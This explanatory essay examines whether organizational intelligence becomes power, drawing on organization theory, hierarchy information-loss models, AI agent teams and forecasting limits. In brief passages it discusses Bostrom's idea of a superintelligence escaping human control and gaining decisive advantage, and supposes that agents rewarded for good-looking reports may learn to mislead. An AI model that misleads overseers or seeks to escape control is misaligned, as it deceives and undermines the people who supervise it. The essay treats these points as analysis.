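# Does organizational intelligence convert into power, and what limits the conversion?

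## What organizational intelligence and power are, and how one could become the other

Organizational intelligence is how well an organization as a whole gathers information, reasons, decides and learns. An organization can have clever members and still lack it. A finance ministry, for example, may employ brilliant economists and still set a foolish budget because their advice doesn't reach the minister. Power is the ability to bring about intended outcomes, even when others resist. Companies, armies and governments pay for research departments, spies and planning staffs largely because they expect greater organizational intelligence to give them more power.

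Conversion is the process by which better information and reasoning become control over resources, people or outcomes. It does not always happen, and an organization can understand its situation well and still lose. Explaining why requires careful definitions, because people use "intelligence" and "power" loosely, and some common definitions make them nearly the same thing.

### What makes an organization intelligent

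The sociologist Harold Wilensky wrote a book called *Organizational intelligence* (1967), on knowledge and policy in government and industry. In his article within the encyclopedia entry *Organizations*, by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, he describes an "intelligence function", which is to gather, process, interpret and communicate the technical and political information that decision makers need. Lobbyists and lawyers do part of this work by keeping in touch with outsiders. Personnel officers and newsletter editors tell leaders what the members think, and economists, statisticians and engineers supply the figures.

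Counting such people would be a poor way to measure organizational intelligence. Wilensky expected organizations to spend more on intelligence when they are in conflict with their surroundings, so a large staff of analysts may be a sign of trouble. He noted that among Washington lobbyists, small groups with few political resources relied on research, while farm groups, veterans' groups and labor unions favored grass-roots campaigns. Comparing research effort with political power in that sample could mislead someone into concluding that research makes a group weak. Spending also does not measure the quality of intelligence, and Wilensky attributed much of the loss of quality to hierarchy, specialization and centralization.

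Haim Mendelson, of Stanford's business school, developed a more mechanical picture in the late 1990s. Mendelson (2017) compares a firm to a network of computers in which some of the processors are people. The network needs sensors to take in outside information, human and digital processors to turn it into decisions, rules about who decides what, and a shared memory so that each decision can draw on everything the firm knows. It also needs to remove bottlenecks, because overloaded processors make late and bad decisions. Finally, it has to work with the networks of other firms.

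Information moves through this system in two feedback loops. The action loop turns available information into action. The learning loop uses new information and experience to improve the firm's picture of its environment. Mendelson's example is the call center. Managers traditionally judged agents by average time on the phone, as if a call were only a problem to dispose of. But a call can also inform product design or reveal a new trend if someone records what the customer said and passes it on. A firm that only wants customers off the line runs the action loop but deprives the learning loop of information.

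Mendelson called the quality of the whole arrangement Organizational IQ. In *Survival of the Smartest*, his book with Johannes Ziegler, it measures a company's ability to process information quickly and make effective decisions.

### What power is

The simplest way to measure power is to count resources. The political scientist David Baldwin criticizes an example of this approach in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). In a 1975 book, Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, scored forty nations with a formula. It adds up population and territory, economic capability, and military capability, then multiplies the total by the sum of a country's strategic purpose and its will to pursue that purpose. The United States scored 35 and the Soviet Union 67.5. The Soviet Union dissolved sixteen years after the book appeared.

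One could instead judge actors' power by whether they get their way, not by what they have. This is closer to what most people mean by power, but it can credit actors with results they did nothing to cause. *Power analysis* (Guzzini, 2010) gives the example of a free rider, who benefits from an arrangement but depends on it and cannot control it. Counting benefits alone would make the free rider look powerful.

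Baldwin treats power as a relation in which A gets B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A claim about power is incomplete unless it specifies or implies its domain (whom A can influence) and its scope (in what respects). Whether a threat works depends on what B wants, so, as Baldwin points out, threatening to beat a masochist will fail however skilfully it is done. The same resource can also help in one setting and hurt in another. Nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with them would certainly lose.

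Baldwin describes a "paradox of unrealized power," in which actors with enormous resources keep losing to actors with few. His leading case is the American defeat in Vietnam. One explanation is that the United States failed to convert its resources into power, because it had the bombs and soldiers but lacked the skill or will to use them. The other explanation is that the United States, in Baldwin's words, "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker," meaning that its resources were the wrong kind for the contest.

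Baldwin prefers the second explanation, mainly because the first can never be proved wrong. An analyst who overestimated a country's strength can always blame its failure on clumsy or timid leaders. Guzzini makes the same complaint about accounts of Vietnam that rest on "conversion failures". Baldwin also thinks the second explanation directs attention to the setting, where the answer usually lies. Political resources have low fungibility, meaning their owner cannot easily exchange one for another. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack has no market in which to exchange that ability for leadership of the Third World.

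The objection applies fully to the study of intelligence. One can say that a well-informed organization's intelligence converted if it wins and that conversion failed if it loses, so no outcome could prove the explanation wrong. Baldwin proposes treating skill as another resource and including the chance of successful conversion in the estimate beforehand, which means stating in advance who is trying to get what from whom. Guzzini points out the drawback that findings become tied to particular situations, and generalizing beyond them takes separate evidence. However, Baldwin ranks information with money and time among the more fungible political resources, though he adds that one can imagine settings in which it becomes a liability.

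### The circularity problem

A quicker way to show that intelligence brings power is to define intelligence so that it must. After comparing definitions by psychologists, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes this as one of the closest to consensus among attempts at a universal definition. Legg and Hutter deliberately left open which mental capacities this ability takes. Planning, abstraction and learning all help, and intelligence is the effect of such capacities.

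Alexander Turner and colleagues define power in almost the same words as this definition of intelligence. Their paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a mathematical study of when agents benefit from keeping their options open, adopts the definition "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals". If both definitions hold, intelligence converts into power by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. It would also follow that the most powerful ruler of any period was probably the most intelligent person alive, which few people believe.

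Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, depends on an agent's situation, while intelligence, as Legg and Hutter define it, belongs to the agent and shows across many environments. A genius in a prison cell therefore has plenty of intelligence but hardly any power. This distinction works well enough for individuals but less well for organizations, because nobody can separate a company from its customers, patents and money to test how it performs elsewhere. In practice, observers tend to judge a company's intelligence by its results and then cite the same results as proof that intelligence leads to success.

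Avoiding this circularity requires a measure of intelligence that does not depend on success. One could score an organization's forecasts before anyone knows who has won, time how long it takes to get from a signal to a decision, or check whether facts known in one department reach the department that needs them. In *Organizational Architecture and Success in the Information Technology Industry*, Mendelson (2000) first defined a measure of organizational IQ, then tested whether it was related to profitability and growth, and found that it was. This order matters more than the label, because a rater who counted decisions as "effective" when they made money would make the reasoning circular again.

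Ability is also different from motive. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank. Conversion concerns what an intelligent organization could obtain if it tried, not whether it would try.

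### From observation to a lasting gain

To turn knowledge into power, an organization has to observe, decide, act, make gains against its rivals and keep those gains.

A supermarket chain that analyses its sales data better than its competitors do might notice that shoppers are moving to smaller packs. Head office then has to believe the analysts and decide to stock more of them. To carry out the decision, the chain needs suppliers who can make small packs, and trucks and staff to get them into the shops. The chain gains if customers leave rivals who have not noticed the trend. Keeping the gain is harder, because any competitor can walk into a shop and see what has changed. The chain will go on earning a rent, which is a return above what competition would normally allow, only if something prevents copying.

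Mendelson's action loop covers the first three steps, and his learning loop carries the results back to the first step. The last two steps depend heavily on other people. Even the step from a good decision to a result may depend little on the quality of the reasoning. In the evidence Wilensky reviewed, precedent and political support mostly determined which US agencies got money, although a well-documented case did improve a new program's chances.

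Some invented numbers show why the later steps matter. Suppose an organization has an 80% chance of getting through each of the observation and decision steps, and a 50% chance of getting through each of the other three. Its chance of completing all five is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 8%. If its observation and decisions became perfect, that chance would rise to 12.5%, and it could rise no further unless the other steps improved. This is saturation, the point beyond which more intelligence adds little or nothing to the outcome. In real organizations, better reasoning may also help with the later steps, for example by finding a cheaper way to act or a position that rivals cannot copy. Much of the dispute is about how far it helps there.

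### How much power for how much intelligence

Gains can be absolute or relative. If two airlines adopt equally good fuel-planning software, both save money, but neither gains an advantage over the other. Absolute gains like these are what matter for many purposes, but in a war or an election relative gains matter, and improvements on both sides may cancel out. Realist theories of international politics, as Guzzini describes them, assume that states care about relative gains in power.

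The average return on intelligence also differs from the marginal return. An army with no information is helpless, so intelligence contributes a great deal to its power in total, but one more analyst might make no difference. An organization deciding whether to become smarter needs to know the marginal return, and the fact that nothing works without intelligence is evidence only about the average.

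A simple formula ties these ideas together. Let power P be proportional to intelligence I raised to an exponent e:

P = k × I^e

Here k is a constant and e is the conversion elasticity, the percentage gain in power from a one percent gain in intelligence, other things equal. It also equals the marginal return divided by the average return. A tenfold gain in intelligence multiplies power by ten if e = 1, but only by about 1.6 if e = 0.2. At e = 0.2, doubling an organization's power would require 32 times the intelligence. These figures are illustrations, not estimates.

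The formula has limits. "Ten times as intelligent" means something only on a scale with a true zero, which IQ does not have, and a different choice of scale would give a different e. If Baldwin is right about scope and domain, an organization also has a different e for each kind of contest. And a constant e cannot describe saturation, because power would keep rising, however slowly. Where saturation occurs, e falls toward zero as intelligence increases. Noughts and crosses is an extreme case, because more intelligence gives neither player an advantage once both know how to force a draw.

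The other extreme is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. The discussion site EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as enough of an advantage to achieve complete world domination, and adds that what qualifies depends on the agent's situation, because a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) attributes human dominance over other animals to distinctive capabilities of the human brain, and infers that a superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive work, could become extremely powerful and possibly escape human control. That outcome depends largely on whether intelligence converts into power as readily among armed states and competing firms as it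 seems to have done between humans and gorillas.

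## How knowledge is lost between those who have it and those who decide

The owner of a small shop sees what customers buy and decides what to order. In a large organization, one person usually makes the observation and another makes the decision, so knowledge has to pass between them. Wilensky's account of intelligence failure is mostly about this transfer. He was interested in cases where somebody in the organization knew and the decision still went wrong. He did not count it as an intelligence failure if nobody in the organization had the relevant message, or if the person who received it had no power to act on it.

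### Why reports change on the way up

In the encyclopedia entry by Blau and colleagues, Wilensky first discusses how hierarchy distorts information. Superiors use what their subordinates tell them to judge those subordinates, who therefore have a reason to make things look good. Subordinates can often do so because they know things that nobody above them knows. Researchers observing factory work found machinists who invented better cutting tools and hid them, which let them keep control of their own pace. Superiors may also not want to listen, since relying on a junior expert weakens their authority. Wilensky expected the worst distortion in organizations with many ranks and few positions at the top. Most people there have no prospect of promotion and little reason to learn anything, while the ambitious tell their superiors only what helps their own careers.

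He thinks specialization may do even more damage. An organization needs specialists because nobody can master everything, but departments compete for money and position, and each holds back information that would help the others. Even a cooperative specialist may know too little about the leader's problem to answer the right question. Rivalry can also help the leader, because departments that disagree will argue for different policies. Franklin Roosevelt was good at stimulating competition between his sources. The benefit disappears if a committee forces the rivals to agree on one text before the leader sees it.

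Leaders who want a complete view often collect intelligence in one central office. The few people there then have too much to read and are too far from events to judge it well. Leaving intelligence with many offices causes delay, because they compete and consult each other warily. Wilensky thought organizations had to balance the two approaches according to their purpose. But he saw a particular danger in central agencies, whose agreed estimates hide how much the analysts disagreed.

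Secrecy leaves fewer people who could spot a mistake. *Enemies of Intelligence* (2010), a blog post based on Wilensky's 1967 book, adds that people with alternative opinions don't get security clearance, so those who do tend to share a viewpoint. Officials often give an unverified secret more weight than a verified public fact. People who employ spies know that the enemy plants false information, so they may dismiss a true report or believe a fabricated one. Wilensky concluded that the most reliable sources are usually open, especially the other side's actions, though wartime codebreaking is an important exception.

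### Pearl Harbor and the Bay of Pigs

Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American code analysts had given urgent warnings about Japanese intentions, but nobody passed them on to the commanders who needed them. *Enemies of Intelligence* stresses the role of rank, noting that subordinate officers saw and understood warning signs that never reached the Army and Navy chiefs. Afterwards, many blamed the lack of a central organization to put the signals together, and the United States created the CIA in 1947.

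In April 1961 the CIA landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, and Cuban forces defeated them within days. The planning was long and had begun under President Eisenhower, but discussion followed rank and officials seriously explored only a few alternatives. Wilensky argues that a centralized agency with a single agreed judgment gave leaders an illusion of security. If he is right, centralizing intelligence, which was the remedy for Pearl Harbor, contributed to a different kind of failure.

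The following year President Kennedy, who had approved the invasion, faced Soviet missiles in Cuba. This time rank and seniority counted for little, and his advisers explored many options in depth. Wilensky inferred that urgency can improve intelligence by pushing people to bypass normal channels. He made a similar comparison for Korea, where President Truman quickly decided to intervene with modest aims, but slower deliberation later led to the aim of unifying the country, which provoked China to enter the war.

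These are only a few cases, and Wilensky knew how each had ended when he judged the deliberations. Kennedy also had the Bay of Pigs to learn from by the missile crisis, so experience may explain the improvement as well as urgency does. Wilensky expected the effect to fade if crises became routine.

Wilensky doubted that reorganization could solve the problem, because each source of distortion also meets a need. *Wilensky on Organizational Intelligence 3* (2010), from the same blog, summarizes his reasons: organizations need specialists to master tasks, hierarchy to control staff, some centralization to coordinate, and some secrecy to compete. The blogger accepts much of this but objects that Wilensky could not have foreseen the alternatives to hierarchy that organizations have tried since.

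### Losses when everyone is honest

Removing careerists and rivalries would not be enough to stop the loss of knowledge. In *Implementing Change*, the political scientist Amy Zegart describes an example by Bendor and Hammond in which every official reports truthfully. An agency has nine analysts, each watching one type of terrorist group in one region. The table shows which analysts see increased activity.

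| | Groups linked to al-Qaeda | Groups linked to Iran | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Region B | Yes | No | No |
| Region C | No | Yes | No |

How analysts are grouped into bureaus can determine whether a warning reaches the president, even when their observations and the rules for raising an alarm stay the same. Suppose there are three bureaus, each with three analysts reporting to a chief. A chief raises an alarm if at least two of the bureau's analysts are worried, and the director warns the president if at least two bureaus raise an alarm. If each bureau covers a region, only Region A's bureau raises an alarm, so the president hears nothing. If each bureau covers a type of group, the al-Qaeda and Iran bureaus both raise an alarm, so the director warns the president.

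An organization loses information when a bureau chief reduces three answers to one. A director who saw every answer would lose nothing. That would be easy with nine analysts, but with nine thousand, someone has to summarize.

Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) models what happens when such losses accumulate. It draws on experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people redrew an owl, each working from the previous person's version, and the final drawing was a recognizable cat.

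In Williamson's model, a subordinate carries out only a fraction α of what a superior intends. The shortfall covers both the reports that lose detail on the way up and the instructions that lose it on the way down. Losses multiply, so after m hand-offs the share that remains is:

Remaining control = α^m

Suppose every manager has ten subordinates. Six layers of management can then supervise a million workers, with six hand-offs between a worker and the top. If each hand-off preserves 90% of the knowledge, about 53% (0.9^6) reaches the top. If each preserved 95%, 74% would reach the top, and at 80%, only 26% would.

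This limits how large a firm can profitably grow. With ten subordinates per manager and 90% fidelity, adding a layer multiplies the workforce by ten but useful output by only nine. The wage bill grows at least as fast as the workforce, so eventually another layer costs more than it brings in. Giving each manager more subordinates would reduce the number of layers, but managers would have less time for each person and might understand them less well.

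The model is too pessimistic because it assumes that nothing repairs a loss further along the chain. Executives can check figures against each other, send auditors or talk to informed outsiders. If 53% is the chance that a message arrives intact, sending it by two independent routes gives a 78% chance that at least one copy does. The economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978) that the result depends on how supervision works. If employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them, the height of the hierarchy does not limit the firm's size. A report can also omit half of what a worker knows while keeping everything the leader needs. The 53% figure illustrates how small losses compound and is not a measurement of any real firm.

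### Information that nobody uses

Knowledge that reaches the decision maker intact may still have no effect. In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March examined empirical studies of how organizations handle information and found that they systematically gather more than they use, yet continue to ask for more. People request reports and don't read them, or receive the information after they have made the decision. This is hard to explain if the purpose of information is to improve decisions.

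Organizations have some ordinary reasons for collecting information they don't use. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), summarizing the paper, explains that the people who collect information are often not the ones who use it, so they may care more about volume than relevance. Managers also know that others will judge their decisions with hindsight, which gives them a reason to cover every possibility beforehand. Some information is for monitoring and only matters when something goes wrong, so it isn't wasted if it goes unused.

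Feldman and March put more weight on symbolism. Modern organizations are supposed to decide rationally, and gathering information is a sign that they do, so it makes a manager look competent whether or not it changes the decision. Misrepresentation also increases the amount of information, because people who want a particular outcome produce information to support it, their opponents do the same, and the decision maker learns to distrust all of it.

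A ministry that commissions many studies may gain authority because it looks well informed, even if the studies don't improve its decisions. Someone who measured its intelligence by its research budget would wrongly conclude that its power came from intelligence rather than from appearing well informed.

Experts do sometimes influence decisions, however. Wilensky's research on labor unions found that staff experts had their greatest sustained influence on matters such as taxes and tariffs, which union leaders regarded as far from the union's core function. Their knowledge was decisive on some highly technical problems even within that core function.

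### Does a group need clever members?

If so much depends on how people pass on and use knowledge, hiring cleverer people may do little for an organization. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested this idea on small groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this tendency in a single statistical factor called general intelligence. Woolley and her colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups.

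In one study, 40 groups of three people solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next for 18%. The groups then played checkers against a computer. That first factor predicted their results fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52. The average intelligence of the members had a correlation of 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

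A second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, found a similar factor. Its final task was an architectural design problem. Individual intelligence predicted how well people did on it alone, but the average intelligence of a group's members did not significantly predict how well the group did.

Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and shared the conversation more evenly (0.41). Groups with more women also did better, largely because the women scored higher on the eye test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict the scores. Across both studies, the members' average intelligence had a correlation of just 0.15 with the collective factor.

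Later research has not settled whether the factor exists. The original team found it again in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, where it explained 49% of the variation in face-to-face groups and 41% in groups that communicated online by text. LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) reports the contrary finding in its title. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on other tasks, half the correlation found with the checkers games.

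The claim that individual intelligence matters little is in more doubt. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, cite studies by Bates and Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. In their own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the scores better than one. Individual and collective intelligence both predicted grades on group assignments, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.47. None of Woolley's three predictors was significant, but this is weak evidence against them because the researchers planned the sample to detect a correlation of about 0.5, and the original correlation for reading emotions was only half that. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a study of pairs, also notes that many people score near the top of the eye test, so it may not distinguish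 well between them.

Together, the experiments support the claim that how a group works affects its results, but they do not show that it matters more than its members' ability. Each experiment also involves only a few people in one conversation, where nobody has to summarize a subordinate's report for a superior.

### Teams of AI agents

An organization of AI agents might avoid some of these losses. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine. It has no promotion to seek, although a developer that rewards agents for reports that look good may train them to mislead in much the same way. Copies of a model can, in principle, share a memory. But the loss in Bendor and Hammond's example would also occur with nine machines, because it comes from how the agency combines reports.

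*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. Other teams had a coordinator, debated as equals, or had both a coordinator and direct contact between agents. Single agents and teams had the same tools and total reasoning budget, so a team could not do better just by doing more work.

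The table compares the average success rates of the best and worst team structures with that of a single agent. The changes are relative, so the 81% gain in finance means a rise from 35% to 63%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computing | 34% | +2% | −19% |
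| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Teams gained the most in finance because the work divides easily. One agent can read regulatory news while others study company filings and operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that all of them could already see. The team used up its budget on messages.

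Kim and colleagues call this cost a "coordination tax". A single agent has everything it has seen in one memory, but agents in a team must compress what they know into messages, much as managers do in Williamson's hierarchy. Single agents took about 7 turns of reasoning per task, teams with a coordinator took 28, and teams whose members could also contact each other directly took 44. The researchers conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four agents.

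Hierarchy also helped in some ways. Teams with a coordinator were less likely than single agents to fail to use facts they had established earlier (8% versus 16% to 25%). Teams whose members worked separately, with nobody checking their answers, succeeded on 37% of tasks overall, while single agents succeeded on 47%. A supervisor that loses information can therefore still be worth having if it catches enough mistakes.

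The researchers suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can do about 45% of the tasks. Office work is an exception, and the effect behind the rule was no longer statistically significant when they accounted for having only six sets of tasks. The strongest models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind those of late 2026. If the rule holds, better models will gain less from teamwork on these tasks, but people will also give those models harder tasks.

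More recent work found a similar limit in software development. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. In the paper's experiments, each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, and more as teams grew beyond that. The amount of text processed is a measure of cost, so this result does not show that larger teams wrote worse software. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends choosing team size as a firm would, by comparing what one more agent adds with what it costs.

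The best team size may change as the technology does. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents that communicated in ordinary language. The researchers suggest that models able to share their internal states directly could avoid some of the overhead.

AI could also remove some hand-offs. If one system replaced four of the six layers in the Williamson example, three hand-offs would remain and 73% of the information would survive instead of 53%. The organization would then depend heavily on that system, which is the danger Wilensky saw in central intelligence agencies. A blind spot in the system could affect every decision, and there might be no rival department with a reason to object.

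## How far ahead better reasoning can see

A decision-maker who knew everything the organization's members know would still have to predict what each choice will lead to. In some systems even a perfect reasoner could not predict very far ahead, which limits what intelligence can contribute to a long-term plan.

### Why forecasts have a horizon

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they change the outcome. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk on the board. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. Measuring the ball's position ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only one or two bounces.

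The same arithmetic applies wherever errors grow at a steady rate. If an error e doubles every d days, it reaches e × 2^(t/d) after t days. The forecast stops being useful once the error reaches some size E, which happens after T days:

T = d × log2(E / e)

Measuring the starting state k times more accurately divides the initial error e by k. If the error doubles every d days, this extends the forecast horizon T by d × log2(k) days. With d = 2, a tenfold improvement adds about 6.6 days, and a thousandfold improvement adds about 20.

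Estimates of d for the atmosphere vary. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* gives two to three days for a model that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1969. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 paper that gives a doubling time of five days. At that rate, a tenfold improvement would add 16.6 days.

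Better measurements seem to help less in the real atmosphere than the formula predicts, because the smallest errors grow fastest. As measurements improve, d shrinks, which *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the "real" butterfly effect. *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* reduced the errors in a weather model's starting state in steps, down to 0.1% of their present size. This thousandfold improvement extended the forecast by only four to five days, and nearly all of that came from removing the first 90% of the error. After that, thunderstorms too small to matter today start to dominate, as Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *The limits of weather forecasting* (2024) explains. This is a clear case of saturation, although the experiment assumed that the model of the atmosphere was otherwise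 perfect.

Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit. They took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted the starting states of its forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts matched the weather that followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86%, and some skill lasted for 33 days. But they used the later weather to find these starting states, and a real forecaster doesn't have that information. Many of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's own flaws, because the same starting states reduced errors by at most 21% in a different AI model.

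Better reasoning can improve forecasts even when the measurements stay the same. AI weather models now beat the best physics-based ones on many measures, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this is because the AI models' training data leaves out fine detail. The models learn how small disturbances affect large weather patterns without tracking each disturbance, whose errors would grow quickly. One version of the Pangu-Weather model, which moves forward 24 hours at a time, gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves forward one hour at a time gives them for only 2.0 days.

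### Randomness and ignorance

Forecasts can fail for reasons other than chaos. A company may not foresee a rival's product launch because it doesn't know a date that everyone at the rival knows. More data, perhaps from a single phone call, would fix this.

No amount of data would make truly random events predictable. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that quantum physics makes some uncertainty at the scale of atoms unavoidable. Chaos can then amplify that uncertainty until it affects things people care about. Opponents can also create randomness on purpose, by choosing their moves with dice.

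Averages may be predictable even when individual events are not. *Lyapunov exponents (2022)*, a short explanation of the standard measure of how fast a system becomes unpredictable, notes that statistical predictions are still possible in the long run. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Likewise, an insurer can set premiums by estimating how many houses will burn down, without knowing which ones.

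Politics and business probably contain all of these kinds of uncertainty. Nobody has measured a doubling time for errors about elections or wars, so the formula is only an analogy there. The best evidence comes from scoring people's predictions.

### Forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the first large study of this kind in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, who were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). However, the experts were anonymous and had little incentive to do their best.

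In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a forecasting tournament that did reward accuracy. Five research teams gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, such as whether a clash in the South China Sea would kill anyone that year. Most questions were about events between a month and a year away. IARPA graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better.

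Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions to learn why some forecasts were better. The project beat the average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters, an hour or so of training, and working in teams or prediction markets each gave an advantage of roughly 10%. Better statistical methods for combining forecasts added another 35%. One such method moves the average forecast closer to 0% or 100%, because if several people each think an event is 70% likely for different reasons, their combined evidence may justify a higher figure.

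Every year the Good Judgment Project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that about 70% kept their status from one year to the next, although critics had expected their luck to run out. Teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%, and the markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%. The project as a whole beat a market of professional intelligence analysts by 25% to 30%, even though the analysts had classified information.

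Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. By comparison, a seven-day weather forecast is now about as good as a four-day one was 30 years ago, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz. The gain in political forecasting is so large that many of ordinary forecasters' errors must come from ignorance or poor reasoning, since chaos and randomness would affect superforecasters too.

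The gain may not continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo writes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years ahead. Few tournaments have tested forecasts over these longer periods, because the organizers would have to wait that long to score them.

### How AI systems compare

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on the kinds of questions usually used in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The top system, from Cassi AI, scored above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. In April, superforecasters still led the best AI on those questions by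 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them, which weakens the comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with past human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new human predictions in the fall. The market questions also come with the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested the benchmark's 527 forecasters, human and AI, and found none that clearly beat that price. A system could therefore do well on these questions by staying close to the market price.

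Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the first problem by running people and AI systems against each other on the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the four highest individual places. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the top ten, losing to the professionals by 12 points.

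de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. In half an hour a model can do work that would take him a week. For one question, a system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This is an advantage against ignorance, and it should be largest where the relevant facts exist but nobody has had time to find them.

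Decision makers usually need conditional forecasts, such as how a tax cut would change the chance of a recession. This is more useful to them than knowing only that the chance is 30%. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to in November thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study forecasts of cause and effect, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

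Both people and AI systems have also done badly at forecasting AI itself. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year, and it then solved one of these famous math problems.

### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that limits on prediction also limit how much power superior intelligence can bring. They accept that AI will far exceed people at many tasks, but claim that its advantage will be much smaller in long-term strategy.

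Barak and Edelman distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design that an engineer can test before anyone builds it, from plans that nobody can judge until they have played out, such as a chief executive's ten-year strategy. As the time horizon grows, events become harder to predict, and at first more skill helps. Past some point, however, even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They cite Tetlock's advice to concentrate on questions in a "Goldilocks zone", which are neither so easy that a rule of thumb will do nor so hard that no method works.

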